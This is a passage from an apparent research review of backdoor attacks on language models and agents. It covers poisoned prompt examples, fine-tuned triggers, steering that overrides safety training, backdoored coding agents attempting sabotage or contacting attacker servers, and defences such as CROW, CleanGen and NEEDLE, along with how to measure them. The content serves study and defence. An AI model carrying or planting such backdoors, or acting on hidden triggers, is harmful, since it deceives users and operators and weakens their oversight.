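| gpt-oss-20b | 81.9% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 98.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 83.7% | 83.8% |

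Fine-tuning was 16 points stronger than the prompt attack on gpt-oss-20b, 12 points stronger on Qwen3 and no stronger on Llama-2. The prompt attack was still strong on every model, so "diluted" describes it poorly.

Fine-tuning may have done more harm to ordinary answers, however. The fine-tuned backdoor appears to have left gpt-oss-20b with a clean accuracy of 74.4% on GSM8K, compared with 93.9% for the model with its original weights. This drop is far larger than any in Hu and colleagues' table, and Truong and Le say the attacker's fine-tuning destroyed some of the model's reasoning ability. They did not train a matched control, but when they fine-tuned the same model on clean data as a possible defence, its accuracy rose to 96.5%. So fine-tuning on this task doesn't always reduce accuracy, although the two runs may have differed in more than the poisoned data.

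Attacks on the weights can also be weak. *BackdoorLLM* includes an attack that edits a few weights directly instead of retraining the model. It worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On Llama-3-8B, it put triggered film reviews in the attacker's category 61% to 71% of the time, which is not much better than the 48% without a trigger and worse than a good prompt attack would do.

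### Testing resistance from safety training

A test of safety training needs a goal that the model would normally refuse, which rules out BadChain's wrong answers to sums and puzzles.

*BackdoorLLM* comes closest, with experiments on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Some models had a backdoor fine-tuned into their weights. Others kept their original weights, and the attacker steered their internal states while they ran. The steered models either wrote a free-form response or chose between a harmful text and a clean one. The table shows the percentage of harmful outcomes with each attack inactive and active.

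| Model | Fine-tuned: inactive | Active | Steered, writing: inactive | Active | Steered, choosing: inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33 | 84 | 24 | 51 | 24 | 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 | 90 | 28 | 25 | 25 | 98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 84 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 95 |

Fine-tuning broke the safety training of all three models. Steering roughly doubled Llama-2-7B's harmful responses but had no effect on the other two models' responses. On the face of it, this supports the view that safety training holds up better against inference-time attacks than against fine-tuning.

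The two experiments need separate baselines. Without any attack, Llama-3-8B answered about a third of harmful requests in the fine-tuning experiment but 68% in the steering experiment, so the scoring or the requests must have differed. The steering scores also fit a test of 520 requests, the sum of the 400 that the attack used to work out how to steer and the 120 set aside for testing. If the test did include those 400, it favoured the attack, which makes the attack's failures on the two larger models more convincing.

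But the other results are hard to reconcile with a general resistance to steering, because the technique that failed against one part of the models' safety training overcame another. Steering made the models write toxic statements about minority groups, which safety training is also meant to prevent. The share of toxic responses rose from 17% to 83% on Llama-2-7B, from 27% to 86% on Llama-2-13B and from 58% to 77% on Llama-3-8B. Steering also succeeded on all three models when they only had to choose a harmful text.

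The failures may also come from a limit on how strongly the attacker can steer the model. Stronger steering eventually turns the output into nonsense, so *BackdoorLLM* uses the most effective strength that still leaves the text reasonably fluent. A detailed answer to a harmful request may need stronger steering than a toxic sentence does. If so, the attack fails because steering damages the text before it overcomes the refusal, and attack strength trades off against output quality on the triggered queries themselves.

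Safety training seems to explain little of why backdoors planted in the weights by fine-tuning succeed less often when their goal is harmful. Liu and colleagues tested six such attacks on seven models. Average ASR was 94% when the goal was to mislabel tweets and 60% when it was to answer harmful requests. But ASR was also only 63% when the goal was to insert a set line into a computer program, which breaks no safety rule. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the difficulty of controlling a long piece of writing.

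The averages hide differences between the seven models. Harmful requests were harder than code for four of them, by 11 to 21 points, so safety training may have given those four some extra protection. The two tasks were about equally hard for one model, and code was harder for the other two.

None of this covers the attack that Hu and colleagues had in mind, a set of poisoned examples in the prompt. *BackdoorLLM* includes BadChain only on reasoning tasks, and Liu and colleagues tested refusal only for fine-tuned backdoors. The nearest case is a coding assistant that Guo and colleagues built from GPT-4o, with hidden instructions that made it use an insecure method in security-related programs. It scored 98% at recognising when to apply the rule, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. This is only a weak test of safety training, because a model that would refuse to explain how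 to commit a crime might still write insecure code.

A better experiment would use poisoned prompts with two goals of similar difficulty, only one of which safety training teaches models to refuse. Researchers would test both goals on a safety-trained model and on an earlier version of it without that training. If safety training is what weakens the attack, the success rate should be lower only for the refused goal on the safety-trained model.

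Training that targets prompt backdoors can defeat them. Truong and Le trained models to look for suspicious triggers and added steps, and to ignore them. The share of responses with the false step fell from more than 80% to less than 1%, even with triggers that were not used in training. Ordinary safety training had evidently not taught the models to do this.

In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a similar habit by rewarding models for flagging and skipping malicious steps, but had much less success. On GSM8K, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses with the false step fell only from 62.8% to 58.9%. The success of defensive training therefore depends on how researchers carry it out.

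### Whether better reasoning makes a model easier to attack

In 2024, more capable models seemed easier to attack with backdoors planted in the prompt. GPT-4 was both the most accurate of BadChain's four target models and the easiest to attack, and Xiang and colleagues concluded that stronger reasoning makes a model more susceptible. *BackdoorLLM* reports the same trend within families of models, but the evidence is mixed. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 had a higher attack success rate than the 8-billion-parameter version on five of the six tasks. For Llama-2, the largest version had a higher rate than the smallest on only three.

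*DarkMind* extends the trend to models from late 2024 and 2025. On the letter puzzle, when the trigger activated the rule, the attack reached its target on 15% of queries with GPT-3.5, 19% with Llama 3, and 94% to 99% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o1. These rates exclude queries on which the trigger failed to activate the rule, so they are not comparable with BadChain's.

The weaker models also lost more accuracy on clean queries. Llama 3's clean accuracy on the letter puzzle fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, while o1's fell from 99.8% to 99.5%. BadChain shows the same pattern. The best models follow the hidden rule most reliably and lose the least accuracy when it doesn't apply, so an attack on a strong model succeeds more often and reduces clean accuracy less.

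Reasoning models might also notice and correct a false step. Xue and colleagues ran BadChain on three undefended models of about the same size. R1-Distill-Llama and Qwen3 are reasoning models, while Llama-3.1-Instruct is an ordinary chat model. The table shows each model's results averaged over four tasks.

| Model, 8 billion weights | Clean accuracy | Added the false step | Reached the target answer |
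|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama | 69% | 36% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct | 66% | 59% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 79% | 75% | 60% |

R1-Distill-Llama was slightly more accurate than the chat model, Llama-3.1-Instruct, and much harder to attack. The difference was greatest on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-Instruct added the false step 83.8% of the time, Qwen3 62.8% and R1-Distill-Llama 29.4%. This does not fit Xue and colleagues' conclusion that more intelligent models are easier to manipulate, which they based on the gap between the two reasoning models, Qwen3 and R1-Distill-Llama. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama by training a model from the same Llama 3.1 family on reasoning traces. That training may have taught it to check its work, or simply to rely less on examples in the prompt.

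*Critical-CoT* found no trend between how well a model reasons and how often it added the false step. Llama-2-13B, by far the weakest reasoner of the three models, added it about as often as Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b.

Whether a backdoor planted in the prompt works may depend more on how readily the model picks up and applies a rule from the prompt than on how well it reasons. Xue and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model half the size of theirs performed well on ordinary questions but was harder to manipulate, which they suspect was due to weaker instruction-following. This would also explain why GPT-4 was so easy to attack with BadChain, which gives the model a clear rule to follow, but so hard to attack with misleading examples about facts, which only contradict what it learned in training.

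Better reasoning has usually come with better instruction-following, which would produce the trend in the older results even if reasoning itself offered some protection. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare versions of one model that differ only in their reasoning training. The newest model in these experiments is gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for the much stronger models people use now.

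## What attack success rate and clean accuracy leave out

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on which outcomes researchers count as successes and which queries they divide by. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when two such rates can be meaningfully compared. It focuses on red teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, and argues that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on mismatched or poor measurements. Backdoor research has the same problem, and clean accuracy is also an incomplete measure.

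### What counts as a success

Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer every triggered question with the same apology, and researchers count an attack as successful only when that exact sentence appears. If a defender alters the model and it then apologises in slightly different words, the attack success rate drops towards zero, but users still get no answer to triggered questions.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, set a more demanding goal for removing a backdoor, which is that the model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. To measure this, a person or another model has to sort the answers into good, flawed, wrong and refused, for the same questions with and without the trigger. The strength of the backdoor is then the share of good answers that the trigger destroys:

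Behavioural success = 1 − (share of good answers with the trigger ÷ share of good answers without it)

This score can rank repairs differently from a count of the exact apology. Suppose a model gives good answers to 80% of questions without the trigger, and two alternative repairs leave that figure unchanged. After the first repair, the exact apology appears in only 5% of triggered answers, but most of the others are refusals in different words and only 20% are good. Behavioural success is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. After the second repair, the apology still appears in 30% of triggered answers, but 56% are good, so behavioural success is 30%. A defender who counted only the exact apology would choose the first repair, even though it mostly changed the wording of the refusals.

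The score also changes how strong a published attack looks. BoT had an ASR of 97.7% on R1-7B, but its trigger lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.0% to 25.0%, a loss of only 73% of the right answers.

For a model that takes actions, researchers also have to decide whether a failed attempt counts toward the attack success rate. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents, models that read files and run commands to complete programming tasks. One of their agents attempted the attacker's action in 41.3% of tests, but because it made mistakes, the action worked in only 32.7%. The lower figure matters more to the attacker, but a company deciding whether to use the agent should look at the higher one, because an agent that attempts sabotage is unsafe even if a mistake makes the attempt fail.

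The choice of denominator can also change the attack success rate (ASR). *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) includes a backdoor that makes a model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person comes up. Its ASR is the share of answers discussing the person that are negative. If a model avoided discussing the person in half of its answers to triggered queries and was negative in the rest, its ASR would be 100% by this measure, but 50% as a share of all triggered queries.

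### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Syros and colleagues tested two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The familiar tasks came from the same collection as the training data, but the models had not trained on them. For each unfamiliar task, the agent did an ordinary job in one of five popular open-source code repositories, where the researchers had hidden the trigger.

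They report the amount of poison as a fraction p of the original clean examples, but they also added one more clean example for each poisoned one. The poisoning ratio, meaning the poisoned share of all training data, is therefore p ÷ (1 + 2p). When they report "50%", a quarter of the training data is poisoned.

| Poisoned examples per 100 original clean ones | Poisoning ratio | ASR on familiar tasks | ASR on unfamiliar tasks |
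|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 8% or less | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25 | 17% | 86% to 100% | 33% to 63% |
| 50 | 25% | 86% to 100% | 84% to 95% |

The first row covers one harmful action, and the other two rows give the range over both models and three harmful actions. Anyone who tested only familiar tasks would see no reason to raise the poisoning ratio above 17%. On unfamiliar tasks, raising it to 25% increased the average ASR from 51% to 89%.

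Researchers who test a backdoor only on familiar tasks may stop at a poisoning ratio where clean accuracy has barely changed. They would then report a strong attack with almost no loss of utility, even though the backdoor would often fail on other tasks. An attack that works on more tasks may need more poisoned data, which could reduce ordinary performance further. Researchers who kept raising the ratio but still tested only familiar tasks could wrongly conclude that the extra poisoned data reduced accuracy without strengthening the attack.

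*Kerkoporta* doesn't show which of these errors would be larger, because it reports ordinary performance only for the models with the most poison. The poisoning ratio also may not be the right variable. Syros and colleagues kept about 2,400 original clean examples throughout, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the ratio, from 240 or fewer to about 1,200. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more in their experiments than their share of the data. If the same is true here, an attacker with a larger clean dataset might get a backdoor that works on unfamiliar tasks at a much lower ratio.

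Some backdoors generalize easily to new tasks. Hughes and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests from one dataset when the trigger was present, and the backdoors also worked on three datasets not used in training. Another trigger, which made a model label dangerous code as safe, had the same effect on text that wasn't code. But complying with a request or answering "safe" is much simpler than inserting a precise command into a long programming task. The three new datasets also consisted of harmful requests, so they differed less from the training data than a new code repository would.

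The software around a model can affect attack success as much as the task does. Syros and colleagues ran their most heavily poisoned agents in three coding programs without changing the weights. The attack succeeded 97% and 91% of the time in the program they had used to produce the training data, 74% and 77% in the second, and 37% and 63% in the third.

### Attack strength before and after later training

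A backdoor that seems to have failed can become strong with further training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to send triggered questions to a server controlled by the attacker. Right after the poisoning, the models almost never did so. Lai and colleagues then trained them on clean data with ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The server returned correct answers, so the models scored well when they used it. On unfamiliar questions with the trigger, the ASR rose from about 1% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from almost zero to 73% for Haiku.

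In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, later clean training weakened the backdoor. The results differ probably because using the server helped Lai and colleagues' models earn a higher score, while switching languages on a trigger gave Souly and colleagues' models no such benefit. An ASR measured before the final stage of training is therefore a poor guide to the finished model's ASR, which could be higher or lower.

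Lai and colleagues also trained models to use the server without any trigger. Haiku then contacted it on about 98% of the training questions but only 13% of unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose to about 30% during the same training. The server held the correct answers to all the test questions, so some of this accuracy may have come from the server rather than the model. An ordinary accuracy score would count the attacker's help as an improvement in utility.

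### False activation and trigger specificity

A backdoor is specific if only its trigger activates it. Measuring this requires at least two activation rates, one with the trigger and one without. Lai and colleagues compared nine trigger phrases for a backdoor that makes Qwen3-8B contact a server. The best group of phrases activated the backdoor on 94% to 95% of queries that contained the phrase and 0% to 18% of those that did not. With some medical phrases as triggers, the model contacted the server on 28% to 29% of untriggered queries, nearly as often as a model trained to do so without any trigger (32%).

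Low specificity can arise because several rules fit the same training data. If every poisoned example contains one odd phrase and no clean example contains anything odd, the model could learn to react to that phrase or to odd text in general. Models that write code can learn the broader rule when the trigger is a change in the code's structure, such as a renamed variable. They may then insert the attacker's code after structural changes that were absent from the training data, while the quality of their ordinary code stays the same. Models can more easily distinguish a trigger written as a comment from other text.

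Testing only plain clean queries would miss most of this problem, as Hughes and colleagues showed with random tokens. A test of specificity therefore also needs queries with phrases that resemble the trigger and queries with unusual text unrelated to it.

Tests also have to be large to rule out rare false activations. If the true rate of false activation is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent queries is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r is 3/n. A test of 100 queries with no false activations is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Using 5,000 ordinary queries per model, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* does, lowers that limit to 0.06%.

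Even a low false activation rate matters because clean queries are so common. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million clean queries a day would have about 1,000 false activations. Each could harm a user or expose the backdoor, yet together they would lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

An average can also hide where false activations occur. One agent in Syros and colleagues' paper had an average false activation rate of 5% across five repositories, but all of the false activations came from one repository, where the rate was 25%.

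### Length and expense

Some backdoors are designed to waste computing power without changing the answer. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues trained reasoning models to write extremely long reasoning traces when a trigger was present. They counted an attack as successful if the trace was more than twice the median length for clean queries. The table shows the results on GSM8K for the version of the attack with the longest traces.

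| Model | ASR | Trace length with the trigger | Change in accuracy with the trigger, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 100% | 63 times as long | −81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 100% | 64 times | −5.3 |
| OpenR1-7B | 100% | 51 times | −26.7 |
| Light-R1-7B | 100% | 57 times | −85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 100% | 55 times | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 100% | 60 times | 0 |

The attack success rate is the same for all six models, although the attack affected them very differently. Liu and colleagues say the attack preserves the final answers, but on GSM8K this is true only of the two largest models. It ruined the answers of two of the smaller ones. Some of the tests may have been very small, since several of the accuracy changes elsewhere in their results match a change of one or two questions out of 15, but a small test could hardly explain a drop of more than 80 points.

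For the two largest models, the behavioural success score would be zero, because the trigger didn't make any right answers wrong. But if cost is proportional to length, an answer that normally costs one cent would cost more than 50 cents. This kind of attack needs a score for length or cost. A success threshold of twice the median isn't enough, because a trace three times as long and one 60 times as long would both simply count as successes.

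The threshold also hides the effect of the poisoning ratio. On MATH-500, Liu and colleagues raised the ratio from 10% to 40% in two models. The ASR was 100% at every ratio tested, and the traces did not get steadily longer. The attack had apparently levelled off at a ratio below 10%, so the tested ratios were too high to show how attack strength and accuracy change together.

Length also affects clean queries. Syros and colleagues measured their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, before poisoning, after it, and after further training meant to restore ordinary performance. The results for the larger model depend on how they treat jobs that ran out of time:

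| 9-billion-weight agent | All jobs | Leaving out jobs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| After poisoning | 47.4 | 56.9 |
| After further training | 47.3 | 57.9 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that further training recovers most or all of the lost performance, but on this test the larger agent recovered none of it if unfinished jobs count as failures, as they would for a user. Poisoning had doubled the number of unfinished jobs from 46 to 92. Further training raised the smaller agent's score on the full set of jobs from 38.1 to 40.9, compared with 42.9 before poisoning.

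The backdoor may not have caused the agents' slowdown. Syros and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to reason at greater length from the model that wrote their training examples, including the clean ones. They also cite a finding that fine-tuning similar small coding models on clean data lowers performance by about five points. Their own agents lost five to seven points, and without a matched control, we can't tell how much of that loss came from the poisoned data.

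### A reporting standard

Researchers could address these omissions by reporting the following for each attack:

- Both scores at several poisoning ratios, from one at which the attack fails to one at which it levels off, with the number of clean examples held fixed.
- The same scores for a matched control, trained several times with different random seeds.
- Clean accuracy on several benchmarks, including hard ones, with error bars. Average output length should accompany each score, and unfinished answers should count as failures.
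- False-activation rates on thousands of plain clean queries, as well as on queries with near-misses of the trigger and with unrelated odd text.
- ASR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks after the last stage of training, with a clear rule for partial successes.

*ToxScreen* shows that much of this is practical. Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 backdoored models at poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%, with a clean control for every configuration. They also measured ASR without the trigger and on unseen datasets. But most of the models used the 10% ratio, so few of them help to draw a curve.

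An invented example shows what the extra measurements could reveal. Attacks A and B each have a poisoning ratio of 5%, and each accuracy score comes from 1,000 questions.

| Measurement | Matched control | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, familiar tasks | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| Clean accuracy, main benchmark | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| ASR, unfamiliar tasks | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Clean accuracy, hard benchmark | 60% | 59% | 51% |
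| False activations in 5,000 plain clean queries | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| False activation with unrelated odd text | 1% | 2% | 45% |
| Average length of a clean answer, tokens | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,600 |

A paper that gave only the first two rows would make the attacks look equally good. But B rarely works on unfamiliar tasks, and it makes ordinary answers 60% longer. On the hard benchmark, the standard error of a difference is about 2.2 points, so B's nine-point loss is real, but A's one-point loss could be chance. With a million clean queries a day, A would activate by mistake about 1,000 times a day and B about 20,000 times.

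Now suppose that the researchers raise the poisoning ratio to 20%. Attack A barely changes. Attack B's ASR on unfamiliar tasks rises 73 points to 88%, but its accuracy on the hard benchmark falls another six points to 45%. A reached the same ASR at a ratio of 5% with almost no loss of accuracy, so B's trade-off comes from its design, and B is not on the frontier.

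## Detecting a backdoor from lost performance, and the cost of removing one

Hu and colleagues argue that some training-time backdoors harm ordinary answers enough for someone to notice. If most backdoors did, users could screen for them by testing models on clean queries. Anyone would notice a nine-point loss like that of the invented attack B, but most measured losses are much smaller. BoT, for example, probably lowered the MATH-500 score by one or two points.

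### How many questions it takes to detect a two-point loss

Suppose that a clean model answers 90% of questions correctly and its backdoored version answers 88%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equally good models (the 5% level). If each model gets its own random sample of questions, the number of questions per model is

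n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket is how much single answers vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the loss, detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many questions. Detecting a one-point loss takes roughly 14,700. At around 90% accuracy, a test with the 500 questions in MATH-500 would reliably detect only losses of about six points or more.

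The tester can use fewer questions by giving both models the same ones. Only questions that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better. If these make up a share d of the questions, the test needs about 2.8² × d / 0.02² questions in total.

| Questions only the clean model gets right | Questions only the backdoored model gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 8.8% | 3,800 |
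| 6% | 4% | 2,000 |
| 3.5% | 1.5% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 0% | 400 |

The first row shows what to expect if the two models' answers were unrelated, in which case pairing doesn't help. But a backdoored model is usually a modified copy of a clean one, so the two should agree on most questions. Some tests are also large enough to detect a two-point loss without pairing, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions.

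### Testing without a clean copy

Both calculations require the clean model, which someone who downloads a finished model seldom has. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender has no access to it, as do Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) in *CROW*, the defence that retrains a suspect model. The tester cannot rely on the publisher's own scores instead, since the publisher may be the attacker.

The user may be able to compare the model with the base model that the publisher started from, but any difference would include all the effects of the publisher's fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning can easily move scores by two points. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean instructions, average performance rose by 0.8% for Gemma-3-4B and 2.0% for Qwen3-4B, with standard deviations across attacks of about 1.8% and 2.4%. Some of the gain may have been recovery from the poisoning,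 but clean training can also lower scores far more than a typical backdoor does. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, it lowered a model's score on a school science test by 45 points.

A user who sees a small loss in performance can't tell whether poison or ordinary fine-tuning caused it. A gain doesn't rule out poisoning either, since the models that Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned scored 10 to 15 points higher than the original.

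Sometimes a backdoor causes no loss of performance to detect. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* considers an attacker who builds the model, controls all its training, and wants it to give biased answers about a topic such as OpenAI. Another model rated the answers' negativity from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7B started at 0.13, and backdoors meant to make it more positive barely changed that score, so only the negative backdoors are a useful test.

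The strongest of these on average was VPI, which uses the topic as the trigger and trains on biased answers written by GPT-4. It raised negativity to 0.38 but left the MMLU score unchanged at 0.46, so even someone who had the clean model could not have detected the attack by comparing MMLU scores. Another attack used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. Raising its poisoning ratio from 50% to 100% tripled negativity from 0.14 to 0.42 but lowered MMLU only from 0.44 to 0.42.

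Other backdoors would be easy to spot from lost performance. Some models that learned their bias against Joe Biden through direct preference optimisation (DPO) scored between 0.19 and 0.23 on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so these models had probably stopped answering in the expected form. One of Min and colleagues' backdoored Llama-2-7B models scored 1.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, the conversation test, although its attack success rate (ASR) was only 19%. A model backdoored by a different attack with the same goal scored 2.72, with an ASR of 65%. Testing for lost performance can therefore catch only badly made backdoors.

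### Retraining the model or checking its output

A defender can also try to remove a suspected backdoor without proof that it exists. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* compares CROW and CleanGen, two defences that don't require knowing the trigger.

CROW relies on a pattern in a model's internal states. The model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Min and colleagues observed that this list changes smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, while a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored one. CROW fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples to reduce

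total loss = ordinary training loss + α × inconsistency

The inconsistency is large when the lists from neighbouring layers point in different directions. To imitate an unknown trigger, CROW first nudges the numbers that represent the input in whichever direction increases the inconsistency. The whole process takes under four minutes on one graphics processor.

In choosing the multiplier α, the defender faces a trade-off much like the attacker's. On a backdoored coding model, raising α from 5.5 to 7 reduced ASR from 0.87% to zero but lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.50. At α = 11, the score was 3.23.

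*CleanGen* (2024) adds a second model, called the reference, and leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged. The suspect model generates a few tokens at a time, and the reference calculates its own probability for each one. If the suspect model assigns a token a far higher probability than the reference does, CleanGen treats the token as a possible effect of a trigger and replaces it with one from the reference. The reference can be weaker than the suspect model, and it can even contain a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it.

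The table shows results for five attacks meant to make Llama-2-7B more negative, averaged over three topics and four poisoning ratios. CBA and EmbedX use particular words as triggers, and the other three use the topic. The original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU.

| Attack | Negativity: no defence | CROW | CleanGen | MMLU: no defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
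| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

CROW lowered the MMLU score in every row, by between 4 and 11 points. It weakened four of the attacks but left VPI, the strongest, slightly more negative than before. CleanGen brought negativity close to its original level in every case without lowering MMLU. However, the defender has to keep two models in memory, which roughly doubles the computing required.

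That comparison favors CleanGen because the reference model was the original clean model. A defender who had that model could use it and discard the suspect one. With a weaker reference model, every replaced token could make the answer worse, so CleanGen might lower utility as well as adding computation.

A few backdoored models scored 0.47 or 0.48 with CleanGen, while the reference model alone scored 0.46. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* also infers from this that backdoor training sometimes improves utility. But no backdoored model scored above 0.46 by itself, and those made by supervised fine-tuning averaged 0.43. Two models can do better together than either does alone if they correct some of each other's mistakes, which would explain the higher scores without any gain from the backdoor.

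### Why removal can damage ordinary performance

CROW lowered the VPI models' MMLU scores by six points without removing the backdoor, so at least that loss came from the retraining itself. This suggests a simpler cause for CROW's losses than the usual explanation, which is that the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities share weights, so a change that removes one also harms the other. Running CROW on a clean model would show how much damage it does when there is no backdoor to remove. Min and colleagues applied it to a clean Llama-2-7B to test whether it also protects against prompts designed to defeat safety training, but they report no utility score for that model.

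Min and colleagues conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness because its MT-Bench scores are similar to those of the backdoored models, and often higher. As a control in their main experiments, they also fine-tuned each backdoored model on 100 clean examples without the consistency term. Across three models and two kinds of backdoor, those versions scored between 0.2 and 1.5 points higher than CROW's on the ten-point scale, but kept far more of the backdoor, with average ASRs of 10% to 78% compared with 0.5% to 7% for CROW. The consistency term therefore seems to lower utility as it removes the backdoor, which the comparison with the backdoored model does not show.

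Kim and colleagues tested five defences on newer models, each with six backdoors. They measured performance as the average relative change in standard benchmark scores, compared with the backdoored model. Their attack success rate (ASR) counts only the attacker's intended response, so it can miss other damage from the trigger.

| Defence | Gemma-3-4B: ASR | Performance | Qwen3-4B: ASR | Performance |
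|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | 99.1% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | +0.8% | 65.4% | +2.0% |
| CROW | 5.0% | −14.8% | 63.3% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | +1.6% | 27.8% | +3.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the known trigger | 29.4% | +0.7% | 29.6% | +1.9% |
| NEEDLE, with the known trigger | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.0% | −0.7% |

CROW removed most of the backdoors from Gemma but greatly lowered its performance. In Qwen, it failed to remove many of the backdoors and still lowered performance. BD-VAX, which looks for suspicious weights before fine-tuning, raised performance but left more than a quarter of the attacks working on average. No method that worked without the trigger removed backdoors thoroughly with little loss of performance.

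Knowing the trigger makes it much easier to remove a backdoor without losing utility. NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, compares the model's internal states with and without the trigger to find the direction in which the trigger pushes them. It then edits the weights so that they can no longer push the states that way. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small loss of utility when repairing models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The defence recovered the trigger and used it to guide retraining on 512 clean prompts. Average ASR fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while utility fell only from 3.57 to 3.56.

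These results suggest that removing a backdoor lowers performance in large part because the defender doesn't know what to remove. A defender without the trigger has to change the model broadly and hope that this weakens the backdoor more than the model's other abilities. Recovering the trigger can be difficult, though. Hughes and colleagues found that the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of their candidates.

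Even when the defender has the trigger, removing a backdoor can weaken the model's safety. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. When they removed the backdoor's direction from one Gemma model without protecting refusals, harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions cut the increase to about six points. Standard benchmarks barely changed in either case, so a defender who checked only those would have missed the loss of safety. Editing all 34 layers of the model instead of the last 23 removed the backdoor completely, but the loss of performance rose from 0.2% to about 4%.

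Disabling parts of a model is a cruder way to remove a backdoor, and it harms normal performance when the backdoor shares those parts with normal behavior. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from one word to another. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, switching off two heads made clean answers worse, while the backdoor still worked on 99% of triggered queries. The rate fell to 84% only when four heads were off. The model also began to refuse harmless requests.

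*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model. Switching off ten of its 144 heads reduced ASR from 100% to 63%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 99% to 70%. Switching off any single head lowered ASR by at most three points, so a defender could not remove the backdoor by disabling one head.

### Scrambling the examples in a prompt

A defender can change a poisoned prompt instead of the model. Xiang and colleagues tested two such defenses against BadChain on GPT-4. The first shuffled the reasoning steps in each worked example, and the second shuffled all the words in those steps.

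On the GSM8K school word problems, shuffling the steps reduced ASR from 97.0% to 37.7% and accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling the words reduced ASR to 0.4%, but accuracy fell to 53.5%. Xiang and colleagues measured accuracy on prompts without poison, so the defence would reduce accuracy this much even for users who had not been attacked.

The loss in performance was large because the defender didn't know which step was false and scrambled the correct ones too. The loss was much smaller on tasks that depend less on a careful sequence of steps. On each of the two sets of common-sense questions, shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points and reduced ASR from more than 99% to 5.3% or less.

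A defender who can scramble the examples in a prompt can also replace them with new ones, which removes the backdoor without hurting the model's performance. These figures are therefore not a lower bound on the performance lost by removing a backdoor from a prompt. Scrambling is useful mainly when the defender has to keep examples from a source that might be poisoned.

### Removal with clean accuracy intact

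Parekh's study also includes a removal that caused no visible loss of performance. The models in the study reason through a sequence of internal states without writing their steps down. The smallest has 124 million weights and solves short logic puzzles. Parekh gave this model a backdoor with an ASR of 100%, then trained it on 9,000 clean examples for 25 passes. The nine training runs combined three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, with three levels of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

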